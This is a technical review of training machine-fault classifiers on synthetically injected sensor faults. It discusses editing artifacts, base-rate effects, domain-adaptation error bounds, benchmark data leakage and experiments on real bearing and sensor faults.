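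The timing of real faults can also depend on the calendar. Some of the spikes that Turowski and colleagues found probably came from the change from summer time to standard time, which packs an hour's consumption into a single quarter-hour. Such a spike appears once a year at a known hour. An injection rule that scatters spikes over the whole year hides this pattern, and the operator may replace a meter when only its clock is wrong.

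A classifier can also learn to detect differences in recording conditions rather than faults. If an engineer uses January recordings as healthy examples and injects faults into July recordings, the classifier can score perfectly by recognising warm weather. Using every healthy window twice, once as recorded and once with a fault injected, prevents this.

### Faults that are missing from the list

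*CAPMIX* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared programs that learn from injected examples to detect anomalies, meaning any unusual stretch of data. NCAD, which injects only isolated outlying points, reached an F1 score of 41 percent on measurements from cloud services, where most anomalies are isolated points, and 22 percent on a collection where most are unusual patterns. CutAddPaste, which replaces whole segments, scored 77 and 70 percent on the same two datasets. However, the programs differ in more than their injections, and on spacecraft data NCAD did slightly better, with 22 percent against 19.

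Basing the list on real faults helps, but does not make the list complete. Turowski and colleagues could assign many, but not all, of the anomalies they saw to four types. They also looked only for technical faults in the metering, and expect unusual consumption to be harder to detect because its values can look ordinary. A classifier that has to name the fault may also mislabel an unfamiliar fault as a familiar one, as the diesel system did. If the program alters only the record, the data show no response from the rest of the machine, as in the example of the pump with a controller.

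### Marks left by the editing

The program that injects a fault can leave traces that no real fault has:

- **A perfectly flat stuck value.** The electronics between a sensing element and the log usually add a little noise, so a real stuck sensor may still flicker in its last digit.
- **A jump at the onset.** Adding 4 °C from one reading to the next creates a sharp edge. A real offset has often been there since before the window began.
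- **Noise that stops.** Replacing part of a recording with a smooth calculated curve removes the sensor's natural scatter. Noise added to exactly ten readings ends just as abruptly.
- **Extra decimal places.** Multiplying 80.1 by 1.05 gives 84.105, in a log that otherwise keeps one decimal place.

A classifier can learn these marks instead of the fault, because they are often easier to detect. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to tell apart two kinds of hand movement, with about 90 percent accuracy. They then added a small spike to the start of every training example of one class, left the test examples unchanged, and trained it again. Accuracy fell to 49 percent, no better than guessing. The spike clearly harmed the network on 24 of the 40 datasets tested.

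An engineer can test whether an injection program leaves marks on the data by injecting a fault of size zero, such as an offset of 0 or a gain of 1. The program still cuts, rescales, rounds and saves the data as usual, so the output should match the original. The engineer then trains a new classifier to tell the zero-size copies from untouched windows. If its accuracy on new windows is clearly above 50 percent, the program leaves marks. With 400 independent test windows, half of each kind, guessing would average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so a score of 60 percent would be strong evidence.

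The fault classifier should also treat the zero-size copies as healthy. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes a similar check for medical imaging classifiers that may diagnose lung disease by spotting a pacemaker or a chest drain. The method changes only the suspected clue in each image, so the correct diagnosis stays the same. If the prediction changes a lot, the classifier was relying on the clue.

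A zero-size fault cannot reveal marks left by injection that grow with the fault, such as the jump when an offset begins. To check for these, the engineer can compare the classifier's results on offsets that begin inside the window and offsets that began before it. If the classifier recognises only the first kind, even though other sensors still show the true temperature, it has learned to detect the jump rather than the offset. A stuck-sensor fault has no zero-size version because the flatness is the fault, but the engineer can add a flicker in the last digit and see whether the classifier still recognises it.

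Ibarra and colleagues also propose an automatic check that measures how strongly the classifier's error responds to each reading, averages this over all examples of a class, and warns if a single reading dominates. It found the marked class in 19 of the 24 datasets and gave no warning for the unmarked versions. The averaging works only if the mark is always in the same place, so the check would probably miss a jump at a random onset.

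### Balanced training sets and rare faults

Engineers often fill a training set with equal numbers of healthy and faulty windows. Attarha and Förster balanced their test sets as well. On a working machine, perhaps one window in 10,000 is faulty. Suppose a classifier detects 95 percent of faulty windows and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy ones. A million windows would give these results:

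| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 95 |
| Healthy | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94 percent, are real. With ten-minute windows, the operator would get about ten false alarms a week and one faulty window every ten weeks. Perfect detection would add only five real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, where the false alarm rate is the limiting factor.

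If the classifier returns a probability, a formula can adjust it to the real share of faults. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' theorem. For two classes it is:

corrected p = p × (r ÷ s) ÷ [p × (r ÷ s) + (1 − p) × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − s)]

Here p is the classifier's probability that the window is faulty, s is the share of faulty windows in the training set, and r is their share in real operation. With s = 0.5 and r = 0.0001, a probability of 99 percent becomes 0.98 percent after correction. The classifier has to return 99.99 percent before the corrected probability reaches 50 percent.

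When r is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. They correct the classifier's probabilities using a first guess, take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeat until the value settles. They tested this on artificial data with a network trained on equal classes. When one class made up 10 percent of the new data, the method estimated 14.7 percent, and accuracy rose from 90.1 to 93.6 percent. For faults that occur once in 10,000 windows, an error of that size would make the estimate useless, because it is hundreds of times larger than the share itself.

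The correction assumes that faulty windows in real operation look like those in the training set but are rarer. It can't fix injected faults that have the wrong shape or contain traces of the editing, and it can't supply missing fault types. It also leaves the ranking of the windows unchanged, so it can reduce false alarms only through a stricter threshold, which also causes more missed faults.

The correction also requires the classifier's original probabilities to be accurate. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) warns that the class proportions a model has effectively learned may differ from those in its training set. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault, carries over in full to the corrected odds. If the classifier returns 99.9 percent where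 99.99 would be right, its odds are about a tenth of what they should be, and after the correction the operator sees 9 percent instead of 50. A training set of a few thousand windows is hardly enough to distinguish 99.9 from 99.99 percent.

### Too close to normal or too far from it

Mou and colleagues use the term "anomaly shift" for a large difference between the distributions of synthetic and real anomalies. Training minimises the classifier's errors on healthy and synthetic examples, but the operator cares about its errors on healthy and real ones. Mou and colleagues distinguish synthetic anomalies that nearly match normal data from those that lie unrealistically far from it.

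A simple example shows how each moves the decision boundary. Suppose a measured quantity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a healthy machine, and a real fault raises the mean to 3. A classifier trained on equal numbers of healthy and synthetic examples with the same scatter puts its boundary halfway between the healthy and synthetic means.

| Mean of the synthetic faults | Boundary | Healthy windows with a false alarm | Real faults detected |
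|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 40% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 93% |
| 10 | 5 | almost none | 2% |

As with the 4 °C offsets, testing on more faults at 10 would not reveal the problem. Mou and colleagues say that anomalies too far from the data can also cause false alarms by distorting the boundary, but in this example they lead to missed faults.

Their program, CAPMix, addresses both problems by giving a weaker label to synthetic anomalies that lie near the average healthy curve and by blending examples so that fewer are extreme. These two steps raised its average F1 score across five datasets from 47.2 to 63.5 percent. About four fifths of that gain comes from the spacecraft data, where the score rose from 18.6 to 84.5 percent. Mou and colleagues suggest that the long windows in that dataset may explain the poor starting score, so the gain may have little to do with anomaly shift. They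 use two-dimensional maps of the data, not measured distances, to show that the new anomalies lie closer to real ones.

A program can also directly limit how far synthetic faults are from normal examples. *Progressive Boundary Guided Anomaly Synthesis for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2024) sets both a minimum and a maximum distance. Choosing good limits still requires some idea of how far real faults are from normal examples.

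### The bound on real-world error

Learning theory has a standard result about training on one kind of data and testing on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call these the source and the target, which here are the synthetic and the real data. Leaving aside an allowance for limited samples, the result is:

target error ≤ source error + D + λ

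- The source error is how often the classifier is wrong on new synthetic data.
- D is the distance between the two kinds of data. Take any two classifiers of the chosen type and compare how often they disagree on synthetic windows with how often they disagree on real ones. D is the largest gap that any pair can produce.
- λ is the combined error, on synthetic plus real data, of the best single classifier of that type.

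The proof compares the trained classifier with that best shared classifier. On real data, the trained classifier can be wrong only where the shared one is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D higher on real data than on synthetic data. On synthetic data, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these error rates and D gives the bound.

An engineer can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell synthetic windows from real ones. If that classifier is right 75 percent of the time on both kinds, D is at least about 0.5, and the bound allows the fault classifier to be wrong half the time. Turowski and colleagues ran this kind of test on windows with real and synthetic meter faults. They concluded that their small network mostly could not tell the two apart, because most of its scores, which measure how far accuracy exceeds a simple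 baseline, were at or below 0.25. If the baseline is 50 percent, a score of 0.25 means 75 percent accuracy.

The bound guarantees a small error on real data if all three terms are small. A large D does not imply a large error, since the actual error may be far below the bound. The bound also has several weaknesses as a guarantee for fault diagnosis.

Calculating λ requires labelled real faults, which the engineer lacks. λ is large when the same readings need different labels in the two sets, for instance when the rule's author treats a pressure 0.5 bar low as a leak but the real machine runs that low on every hot day. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that making the two sets look alike can create such conflicts. In its example, recast here as faults, the synthetic readings run from −1 to 0 and those above −0.5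 are faulty, while the real readings run from 1 to 2 and those below 1.5 are faulty. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 faulty is always right. Shifting the synthetic readings up by 1 and the real ones down by 1 makes both run from 0 to 1, so D becomes zero. But readings above 0.5 are now faulty in the synthetic set and healthy in the real one, and readings below 0.5 are the reverse, so a classifier that is perfect on the synthetic readings is wrong about every real one.

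The bound also applies to the average error over all windows. If one window in 10,000 is faulty, a classifier could miss every fault and still meet a bound of 0.01 percent.

Finally, the allowance for limited samples can be very large. For a linear classifier with the 900 numbers of a ten-minute Porto window as input, 10,000 unlabelled windows of each kind and 95 percent confidence, the allowance is about 5.3, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 53 million windows of each kind, or roughly a thousand years of recording. The bound is therefore more useful for listing what can go wrong than for calculating a limit on error.

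Adding more synthetic data cannot guarantee that a classifier will work on real faults. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that two real situations can be consistent with the same source data (here, the data with injected faults) and still require different predictions, so no method that uses only source data can guarantee a low error in both. The book also describes a newer approach in which the program receives unlabelled real data too, and may leave some of it unclassified.

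### How realistic does an injected fault need to be?

Despite these mismatches, a synthetic fault may need to be realistic only in the respects that separate the classes. Ali and colleagues' results support this. They trained a network on synthetic motor faults whose peaks had the wrong height and often the wrong direction, and it detected real faults perfectly on the main dataset.

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) scatters synthetic anomalies evenly over the whole space of possible inputs. They help the program learn where normal data are common so that it can flag everything else, and are not meant to resemble any real anomaly. In the paper's tests, scores on validation data with known and synthetic anomalies were almost always high, and usually perfect, but scores on unknown anomalies were sometimes low.

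An unrealistic feature of an injected fault is least likely to cause harm when it never reaches the classifier. For example, the envelope spectrum that Wang and colleagues used largely removes the pitch of the ringing metal, so an injected impact can have the wrong pitch without much harm, but it still needs to repeat at the right rate.

For features that reach the classifier, the synthetic faults have to lie close to the real ones that are hard to detect. *LLM as an Algorithmist* (2025) argues that training on synthetic anomalies near the boundary helps if each difficult real anomaly is close to a synthetic one. This is easy to arrange with a single measurement. A classifier trained on offsets of 1 °C will normally also recognise an offset of 4 °C in the same direction, because it lies further beyond the boundary. With many measurements, a real fault may lie in a direction that no synthetic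 fault covers, such as a changed relationship between two sensors whose separate readings are normal. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) sets a stricter requirement, that the alteration used to create synthetic anomalies should imitate whatever produces the real ones. It reports that the choice of alteration and its settings greatly affect accuracy.

Synthetic faults need to be more realistic to train a classifier to name faults than to detect them, because they must also differ from each other as real faults do. This probably explains why Ali and colleagues' network could detect faults at zero load but not name them. A peak in roughly the wrong place is enough to show that a motor isn't healthy, but a broken bar and a short circuit differ mainly in where their peaks lie.

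## How well do the trained classifiers recognise real faults?

Few experiments train a classifier on synthetic faults and then test it on faults that arose some other way. These experiments cover air-quality sensors, bearings and a high-voltage switch. Their classifiers usually detect a fault but often misidentify its type. They also score well below the near-perfect results common in fault-diagnosis papers, largely because most of those papers use easier tests.

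The test faults in these experiments vary in how realistic they are. Some are holes that a technician drilled into a bearing, which are real physical damage but have an artificial shape. Others grew in bearings that ran overloaded on a test rig, and a few sensors had aged in use. None of the experiments on machines used failures from ordinary service.

### Sensors that aged, overheated or got dirty

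Attarha and Förster compared nine ways of injecting a fault, using their aged, overheated and soiled sensors as the test. They labelled readings by the datasheet tolerances of 50 parts per million for carbon dioxide, 2 °C for temperature and 5 percent for humidity.

For each quantity, Attarha and Förster made nine training sets by altering healthy readings with a bias, a gain error, noise, a drift, or one of five combinations of these. A tenth set contained real faults. All ten sets had the same size and the same healthy readings, so only the faults differed. On each set, the researchers trained a support vector classifier, which draws the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, and a convolutional neural network. The table shows how often the support vector classifier was right about real test readings for six of the ten sets.

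| Faults in the training data | Humidity, degraded sensor | Humidity, soiled sensor | Temperature | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 61.3% | 44.1% | 61.9% | 50.1% |
| Drift | 61.3% | 44.1% | 61.9% | 62.8% |
| Bias | 70.5% | 79.3% | 38.6% | 81.3% |
| Gain | 79.3% | 77.9% | 61.4% | 87.6% |
| Noise, gain and bias | 84.4% | 83.4% | 65.7% | 88.6% |
| Real faults | 85.3% | 84.8% | 63.1% | 88.9% |

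In both humidity tests and the carbon dioxide test, training on faults from the combined formula came within about 1.5 points of training on real faults. Most of this performance came from gain, which reached 87.6 percent on its own for carbon dioxide. Adding bias and noise raised that by only one point.

The 61.3 percent accuracy for noise is worse than it looks, because the classifier gave every reading the same label. Its precision, the share of its positive labels that were correct, was also 61.3 percent, and its F1 score of 0.76 implies that it missed no positive reading. These figures are consistent only if it labelled every reading positive. If "positive" has its usual meaning of "faulty", the classifier labelled every reading faulty, and 61.3 percent of the test readings were. Attarha and Förster define the terms inconsistently, so the label may have been "normal" instead, which would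 be no more useful. The same thing happened in three of the four tests on drift.

The temperature test provides little evidence about any of the formulas, because giving every reading the same label would score 61.9 percent and even training on real faults scored only 63.1 percent.

Attarha and Förster tried different fault sizes for each formula and published only the best result, so the combined formula's 84.4 percent shows what it can achieve with well-chosen sizes. An engineer with no real faults to test on could not tell which sizes work best, and the combined formula requires three of them, so the engineer should not expect to match that score at the first attempt. The experiments also involved at most five faulty sensors, of two models.

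The neural network's results are too erratic to use. On the degraded humidity sensors, its accuracy was 86.4 percent after training on gain and noise faults, 75.3 percent when bias faults were added, and 62.3 percent after training on real faults. The 86.4 percent also contradicts the reported precision of 0.615 and F1 score of 0.758, which imply an accuracy of about 61 percent on this test set.

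### Bearings damaged by tools and by running

The best-known comparison of artificial and real damage in machines comes from Paderborn University in Germany. *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* (Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues, 2016) presents recordings of bearing-housing vibration and motor current for 32 ball bearings of one type. Six bearings were healthy, 12 had damage made with tools, and 14 had damage from running. The artificial damage included trenches cut by electric sparks, drilled holes, and rough pits made with an electric engraver. To produce the real damage, the team ran 108 bearings under a heavy load with thin oil, and 18 developed damage, mostly pits from metal fatigue.

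Lessmeier and colleagues trained seven algorithms on one healthy bearing and six damaged with tools, then tested them on another healthy bearing and ten damaged by running. The algorithms labelled each recording as healthy, outer-ring damage or inner-ring damage. Using vibration data, the individual algorithms labelled 62 to 66 percent of recordings correctly, and a majority vote among them scored 75.0 percent. Using motor current, the best algorithm scored 60.9 percent and the vote scored 45.9 percent. Of the 220 test recordings, 100 had inner-ring damage, so always answering "inner-ring damage" would score 45.5 percent. Three of the algorithms scored exactly 45.5 percent on motor current.

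The vote labelled all 20 healthy recordings as healthy and all 200 damaged ones as damaged. Its accuracy was 75 percent because it mistook 55 of the 100 outer-ring recordings for inner-ring damage. Detection was also perfect on the motors of Ali and colleagues, but accuracy in naming the condition was only 85 percent. In the Paderborn test, though, the absence of false alarms is based on a single healthy bearing.

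Lessmeier and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on damage caused by running the bearings, with different bearings in the two sets. The classifiers' vote was right 98.3 percent of the time from vibration data and 93.3 percent from current data. The researchers concluded that artificial damage is apparently not enough to train a classifier for realistic use.

The size of the gap is less certain than that conclusion suggests. Three of the seven algorithms did no better on vibration after training on real damage, and the neural network fell from 65.5 to 44.2 percent. In the second experiment, the algorithms also learned from three healthy bearings instead of one, which may account for part of the improvement.

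Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, could not reproduce the 98.3 percent. They trained classifiers on some of the healthy and naturally damaged Paderborn bearings and tested them on the others, over 100 different splits. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen recording with a certain fault a higher score than one without it. Guessing yields 50 percent and perfect ranking yields 100. Their best network averaged 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 13 points between splits. AUROC and accuracy are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that even classifiers trained on real damage have difficulty recognising it in an unfamiliar bearing.

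Later work has kept the Paderborn test of training on artificial damage. *A Robust Deep Learning System for Motor Bearing Fault Detection* (2023) uses both original splits and describes the one that trains on real damage as less challenging. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) set an easier task, separating healthy bearings from those with outer-ring damage. They trained three neural networks on healthy bearings and bearings with damage made with tools, all running at 1,500 revolutions per minute. For comparison, they automated an engineer's usual check, which looks for energy at the frequency of balls striking a pit in the outer ring. The table shows the share of quarter-second pieces of recording from bearings with real damage that each method detected as faulty.

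| Method | 1,500 rpm, as in training | 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 96% | 58% |
| LSTM (a network that processes the signal in sequence) | 81% | 52% |
| Fully connected network | 64% | 46% |
| Engineer's check | 75% | 84% |

The networks became much worse at recognising faults at a speed they had not trained on. The engineer's check still worked, partly because the frequency it uses changes with the speed. Decker and colleagues also gave the check an unfair advantage by using the correct labels to choose its threshold separately for each dataset. About a third of its alarms were false at either speed.

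The convolutional network raised few false alarms, but the test made them easy to avoid because every healthy bearing in it had also supplied training data. The Paderborn collection has 60 four-second recordings of each bearing at 1,500 revolutions per minute, which make 960 quarter-second pieces. Five healthy bearings would supply only 4,800 pieces, and the training set had about 5,300 healthy ones, so it must have included all six healthy bearings. In practice, the network would have to classify an unfamiliar healthy bearing after every replacement.

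Decker and colleagues also measured how much each network relied on the frequencies an engineer would check. The convolutional network relied on them most and the fully connected network least. The networks' detection rates on real damage followed the same order.

### Training on simulations and testing on measurements

In *Development of Bearing Fault Detection Models using Multibody Simulation Training Data* (2026), Giraudo, Di Maggio and colleagues trained a classifier only on simulated vibration and tested it on measurements from a large spherical roller bearing. Their simulation calculates the movements of both rings, the cage and 38 rollers. They simulated a healthy bearing and bearings with localised damage in either ring at nine speeds, then reduced each stretch of about 1.2 seconds to 23 numbers describing the vibration. A very small neural network, with nine neurons in its hidden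 layers, learned to label these stretches as healthy or damaged.

On the measurements, the network raised false alarms on 8.8 percent of healthy stretches and missed 15.5 percent of damaged ones. It mostly missed inner-ring damage at low speed, where the rollers strike the pit with little energy. False alarms were slightly more likely at high speed. Giraudo and colleagues suggest that a healthy bearing vibrates more at high speed and so resembles a damaged one, which the simulation did not reproduce. At 8.8 percent, a monitor judging one stretch after another would raise a false alarm about every 14 seconds, so an operator would have to combine the results from many stretches before acting.

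These error rates probably would not carry over to a machine in service. Giraudo and colleagues standardised the simulated and measured data separately, using each set's own mean and standard deviation. Both values depend on the share of stretches that are damaged, which was 71 percent in the simulations and 63 percent in the measurements but would be close to zero on a working machine.

Suppose a feature is always close to 0 on healthy stretches and close to 1 on damaged ones. Standardising the simulated data turns these values into −1.55 and 0.65, so a classifier would place its boundary halfway, at about −0.45. In the measured data they become −1.31 and 0.76, and the boundary still separates them. If the machine has only ever been healthy, standardising gives the healthy stretches a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of them would then lie above −0.45 and cause false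 alarms. Standardising both sets by their healthy stretches alone would avoid these false alarms, but the classifier would have to be tested again. The measured damage was also artificial, made by machining pits 2 millimetres across.

In *Condition Monitoring of Ball Bearings Based on Machine Learning*, Kahr, Kovács and colleagues (2022) simulated a small ball bearing with holes of different sizes in its rings. The simulated vibration was roughly 100 times stronger than the measured vibration, so they rescaled it and added it to a recording of a healthy bearing. A convolutional network trained on the combined signals was 98 percent accurate on its training data. Kahr and colleagues then tested the network on real bearings with holes of 0.5 to 1.2 millimetres drilled through the outer ring.

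On average, the network trained on simulated faults gave the category closest to the bearing's true condition a probability of 60.5 percent, compared with 88.3 percent for a network trained on measurements. It confidently recognised healthy outer rings and the largest holes, but not the 0.5-millimetre hole. One bearing with a 0.9-millimetre hole scored below 25 percent for every type of damage. All the inner rings were undamaged, but the network failed to recognise them as healthy in the bearings with the three largest outer-ring holes. Kahr and colleagues do not know why. Some of the recordings used to calculate the 88.3 percent came from the same bearings as that network's training data, so the comparison may make the simulated faults look worse than they are.

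Kahlen and colleagues had no recordings of a faulty disconnector, so they hung weights of 4.5 to 22.6 kilograms on the arms of a real one to imitate ice, corroded joints or a damaged spring. They trained networks on 20,000 simulated operations and tested them on seven measurements of the motor current taken with these weights attached. The network with the highest score on synthetic data classified all seven as normal. Another network detected every weight of 18.1 kilograms or more, and a third detected every weight of 13.6 kilograms or more, but Kahlen and colleagues had selected these two partly because their outputs for the same seven measurements were plausible.

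Other networks failed too. Of all the networks trained with the same definition of a fault, 65.7 percent detected heavier weights more often than lighter ones, 15.0 percent never reacted, and 19.3 percent gave outputs unrelated to the weight. The test was hard because extra weight was not among the seven simulated faults. It was also small, with only seven measurements across four weights, two of which were measured only once.

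Results vary between products too. *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026) covers camera images instead of sensor recordings, but its classifier was also trained on normal examples and synthetic defects, then tested on real defects. Its AUROC on MVTec AD, a public collection of product images, was 99.5 percent for surfaces and 87 percent for objects. On small load carriers, the reusable boxes that factories use to move parts, its AUROC was only 70 percent, but adding a tenth of the real defects to the training set raised it to 88 percent.

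The classifiers scored lowest on the boxes, probably because the synthetic defects changed the images differently from real ones. The average change from a normal image to a defective one can be drawn as an arrow. For one type of box, the arrows for synthetic and real defects were 73 degrees apart, and larger angles went with lower scores. A good result on one public collection is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on another product.

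### The same bearing in training and in the test

Many papers on bearings report much higher scores than any of these. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 and found that 17 reported results above 97 percent. Eight of the 18 split their data at random, nine split it by an operating condition such as load or speed, and one did not explain its split. Either kind of split can put recordings of the same physical bearing in both the training and test sets. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches the training process.

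Every bearing vibrates a little differently because of how it was made and mounted. If each bearing in a dataset has only one condition, a classifier can identify the condition by recognising the bearing. Suppose bearing A is healthy, while bearing B has a pitted ring and sits slightly askew on the rig. A classifier that learns to detect the crooked mounting will be right about every recording of A and B, at any load, without learning anything about pits. It will then fail on a pitted bearing that is mounted straight.

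Vieira and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial data for 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Each bearing had three measurements weakly related to the fault and one that strongly indicated only which bearing it was. The best possible classifier would correctly classify only 90.3 percent of examples from new bearings. A simple classifier scored above that limit when tested on examples from the bearings it was trained on, which it could do only by memorising the bearings.

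Overlapping windows are an extreme case. *Neural Factorization-based Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2025) describes cutting the Case Western recordings into windows of 1,024 readings, each sharing half its readings with the next, and setting aside 20 percent of the windows for testing. A typical test window shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after it. If the test windows are chosen at random, both neighbours are in the training set for about 64 percent of them (0.8 × 0.8), so the classifier has already trained on every reading in those windows.

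Vieira and colleagues review four earlier studies that replaced the usual splits with stricter ones. Accuracy fell from near 100 percent to around 40 to 60 percent, depending on the set-up. Leakage in the usual splits could explain the drop, but some of it may have come from holding bearings back for testing, because classifiers trained on fewer bearings are usually worse.

To separate the two causes, Vieira and colleagues trained each network once and changed only the test recordings. The table shows the average AUROC for networks that took the vibration signal directly as input. The Ottawa collection, from the University of Ottawa, covers 20 bearings, each recorded when healthy and at two degrees of damage.

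| Source of the test recordings | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 87% | 54% | 63% |
| Training bearings in another condition | 90% | 87% | 100% |
| Training bearings, repeat recordings in the same condition | not tested | 99% | not tested |
| Later part of the training recordings | 99.9% | 99% | 100% |

For Ottawa, "another condition" means that some test recordings show a training bearing with worse damage, and for the other two collections it means a different load or speed. The networks were identical within each column, so the number of training bearings cannot explain the differences within a column. On Case Western, a network trained on three recordings, one for each kind of fault, ranked the same three bearings perfectly at other loads but did little better than chance on other bearings.

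Leakage can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong method, because it inflates the scores of classifiers that memorise well. In the strict Case Western test, a random forest that used measurements chosen by engineers had an AUROC of 85 percent, against 75 percent for the best neural network. Training on more bearings improved the results on every collection, even when Vieira and colleagues kept the number of training examples the same.

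Leakage is hard to avoid with the Case Western collection because it contains only two healthy bearings, one at each end of the motor. Vieira and colleagues avoided it by training on the healthy bearing at one end and testing on the one at the other. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) states that its Case Western tests cover changes in operating conditions, not independent bearings.

The Case Western faults aren't natural either, although the collection is the most widely used benchmark in the field. All of them are spark-cut pits, from 0.18 to 0.71 millimetres across. When researchers test a classifier trained on synthetic pulses on these "real" faults, as Wang and colleagues did, they learn whether it can recognise clean machined pits. Lessmeier and colleagues warn that such damage has abrupt edges that real pitting lacks.

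Fault injection can also cause leakage. If an engineer makes ten faulty copies of one healthy recording and then splits the copies at random, the same background noise will appear in both the training and test sets. Vieira and colleagues warn against altering data before splitting it. The safe order is to assign each machine to the training or test set before injecting any faults.

### Test faults that follow the training rule

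Even a careful split between training and test data can't show whether a classifier recognises real faults if the same rule generated the faults in both sets. Suppose an engineer believes that a thermocouple's reading suddenly drops by 4 °C when it comes loose. In reality, the reading sinks over several minutes and wavers as the sensor touches the surface again. A classifier trained on the sudden drop can score 99 percent on new synthetic examples, made with data from machines that weren't in the training set, and still miss every loose thermocouple. The engineer's mistake can't lower the score because it is in both sets.

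Tests on synthetic faults are common because they need no real ones. The NASA experiment and Dahiya and Gupta's diesel study each tested on faults made with the same formulas as the training faults. Dahiya and Gupta used different fault sizes for development and testing, which shows that their system can handle sizes not used in development. Its diagnoses were correct 92.1 percent of the time, but this measures only its ability to recognise five formulas on one engine. When the formulas changed, to a stuck sensor or an offset that grew with load, the system gave nearly every group one of its five existing labels.

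Kahr and colleagues' network reached 98 percent accuracy on simulated data, but on drilled bearings it gave the right category an average probability of 60.5 percent. The two figures measure different things, but a reader who saw only the first would not expect the second. Kahlen and colleagues' result is more troubling, because the synthetic score did not identify the better network.

### What a test on injected faults can show

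Injected faults have one advantage for testing. The engineer knows exactly how large each injected fault is, whereas the size of a real fault is rarely measured. The engineer can inject the same kind of fault at increasing sizes into healthy recordings from machines outside the training set, and find the smallest size that the classifier reliably detects.

For example, suppose a temperature sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C per reading, and the true temperature is known. A program averages each window of six readings and raises an alarm when the average is too high. The average has a standard deviation of about 0.12 °C, so for a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the threshold has to be 0.28 °C above the true temperature. A constant offset of 0.28 °C would then trigger the alarm only half the time. The engineer can report that the program detects constant offsets of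 0.44 °C or more in at least 90 percent of windows, with false alarms in 1 percent of healthy ones.

*ARGUS* (2026), which presents software for monitoring the health of particle detectors, plots the detection rate against severity separately for each kind of fault. It includes faults that are hard to detect, such as gains of 0.95 and 1.05. These show where the monitors stop working, which a single average over all faults would hide. The paper cautions that for some faults, tests with synthetic faults cannot bound the detection rate. It also notes that the measured rates do not transfer to other kinds of detector, and recommends adding the failures that users observe and repeating the test.

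A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If the classifier misses constant offsets of 0.2 °C, it will miss a real sensor that is off by a constant 0.2 °C, because the arithmetic is the same. But detecting offsets of 0.5 °C doesn't show whether it would detect a fault like that of the sensor in Attarha and Förster's first column, whose errors no single offset could reproduce. The false alarm rate is more reliable than either result, provided the healthy recordings come from machines and conditions that the classifier has not trained on, because measuring it requires no synthetic faults.

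## What improves recognition of real faults?

Many methods that help a classifier recognize real faults also train it on some real data beyond the healthy recordings into which faults are injected. Unlabelled data are the easiest to collect, because a monitored machine produces them anyway. Domain adaptation uses them to make the classifier represent synthetic and real examples similarly.

### Three networks in competition

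The standard version of domain adaptation, which Wang and colleagues took as their starting point, trains three neural networks together:

1. A feature extractor turns each recording into a short list of numbers, called features. Wang and colleagues used 256.
2. A classifier predicts the machine's condition from the features. Only synthetic recordings train it, because only they have labels.
3. A discriminator uses the same features to guess whether the recording is synthetic or real.

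Training improves the discriminator's guesses. At the same time it changes the feature extractor so that those guesses get worse, without spoiling the classifier's results on synthetic faults. The extractor and the classifier together minimise

classification error − λ × discrimination error

where λ sets how much fooling the discriminator counts. Ideally, the features keep whatever distinguishes an inner-ring pit from an outer-ring pit and lose whatever distinguishes a synthetic pit from a real one. This shrinks the distance D in the bound on real-world error. After training, the engineer discards the discriminator and passes real recordings through the other two networks.

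### Too few real faults to match

The discriminator compares the two collections as wholes and ignores the classes. Suppose the synthetic collection has equal numbers of recordings for the healthy state and each of three faults, so that 75 percent of it is faulty, while only 1 percent of the real collection is. If the extractor made the two collections indistinguishable to the discriminator, the features would be distributed identically in both, and the classifier would label the same share of each collection faulty. A classifier that was always right about the synthetic recordings would then call 75 percent of the real ones faulty, and at least 74 percent of the real recordings would be false alarms.

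Training usually stops before that point, but it still has some of the same effect. The real recordings are mostly healthy, so the extractor learns to represent synthetic faults more like healthy recordings, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

Wang and colleagues measured part of this effect on the Case Western bearings. They trained a classifier on synthetic versions of three faults (inner ring, outer ring and rolling element) plus healthy recordings, then adapted the classifier to unlabelled real recordings of all four conditions. They then reduced the number of real rolling-element fault recordings while keeping 1,200 recordings of every other condition. Each score is the mean of the four per-condition accuracies.

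| Real rolling-element recordings | Standard adaptation | Class-aware adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| 240 | 82.0% | 83.5% |
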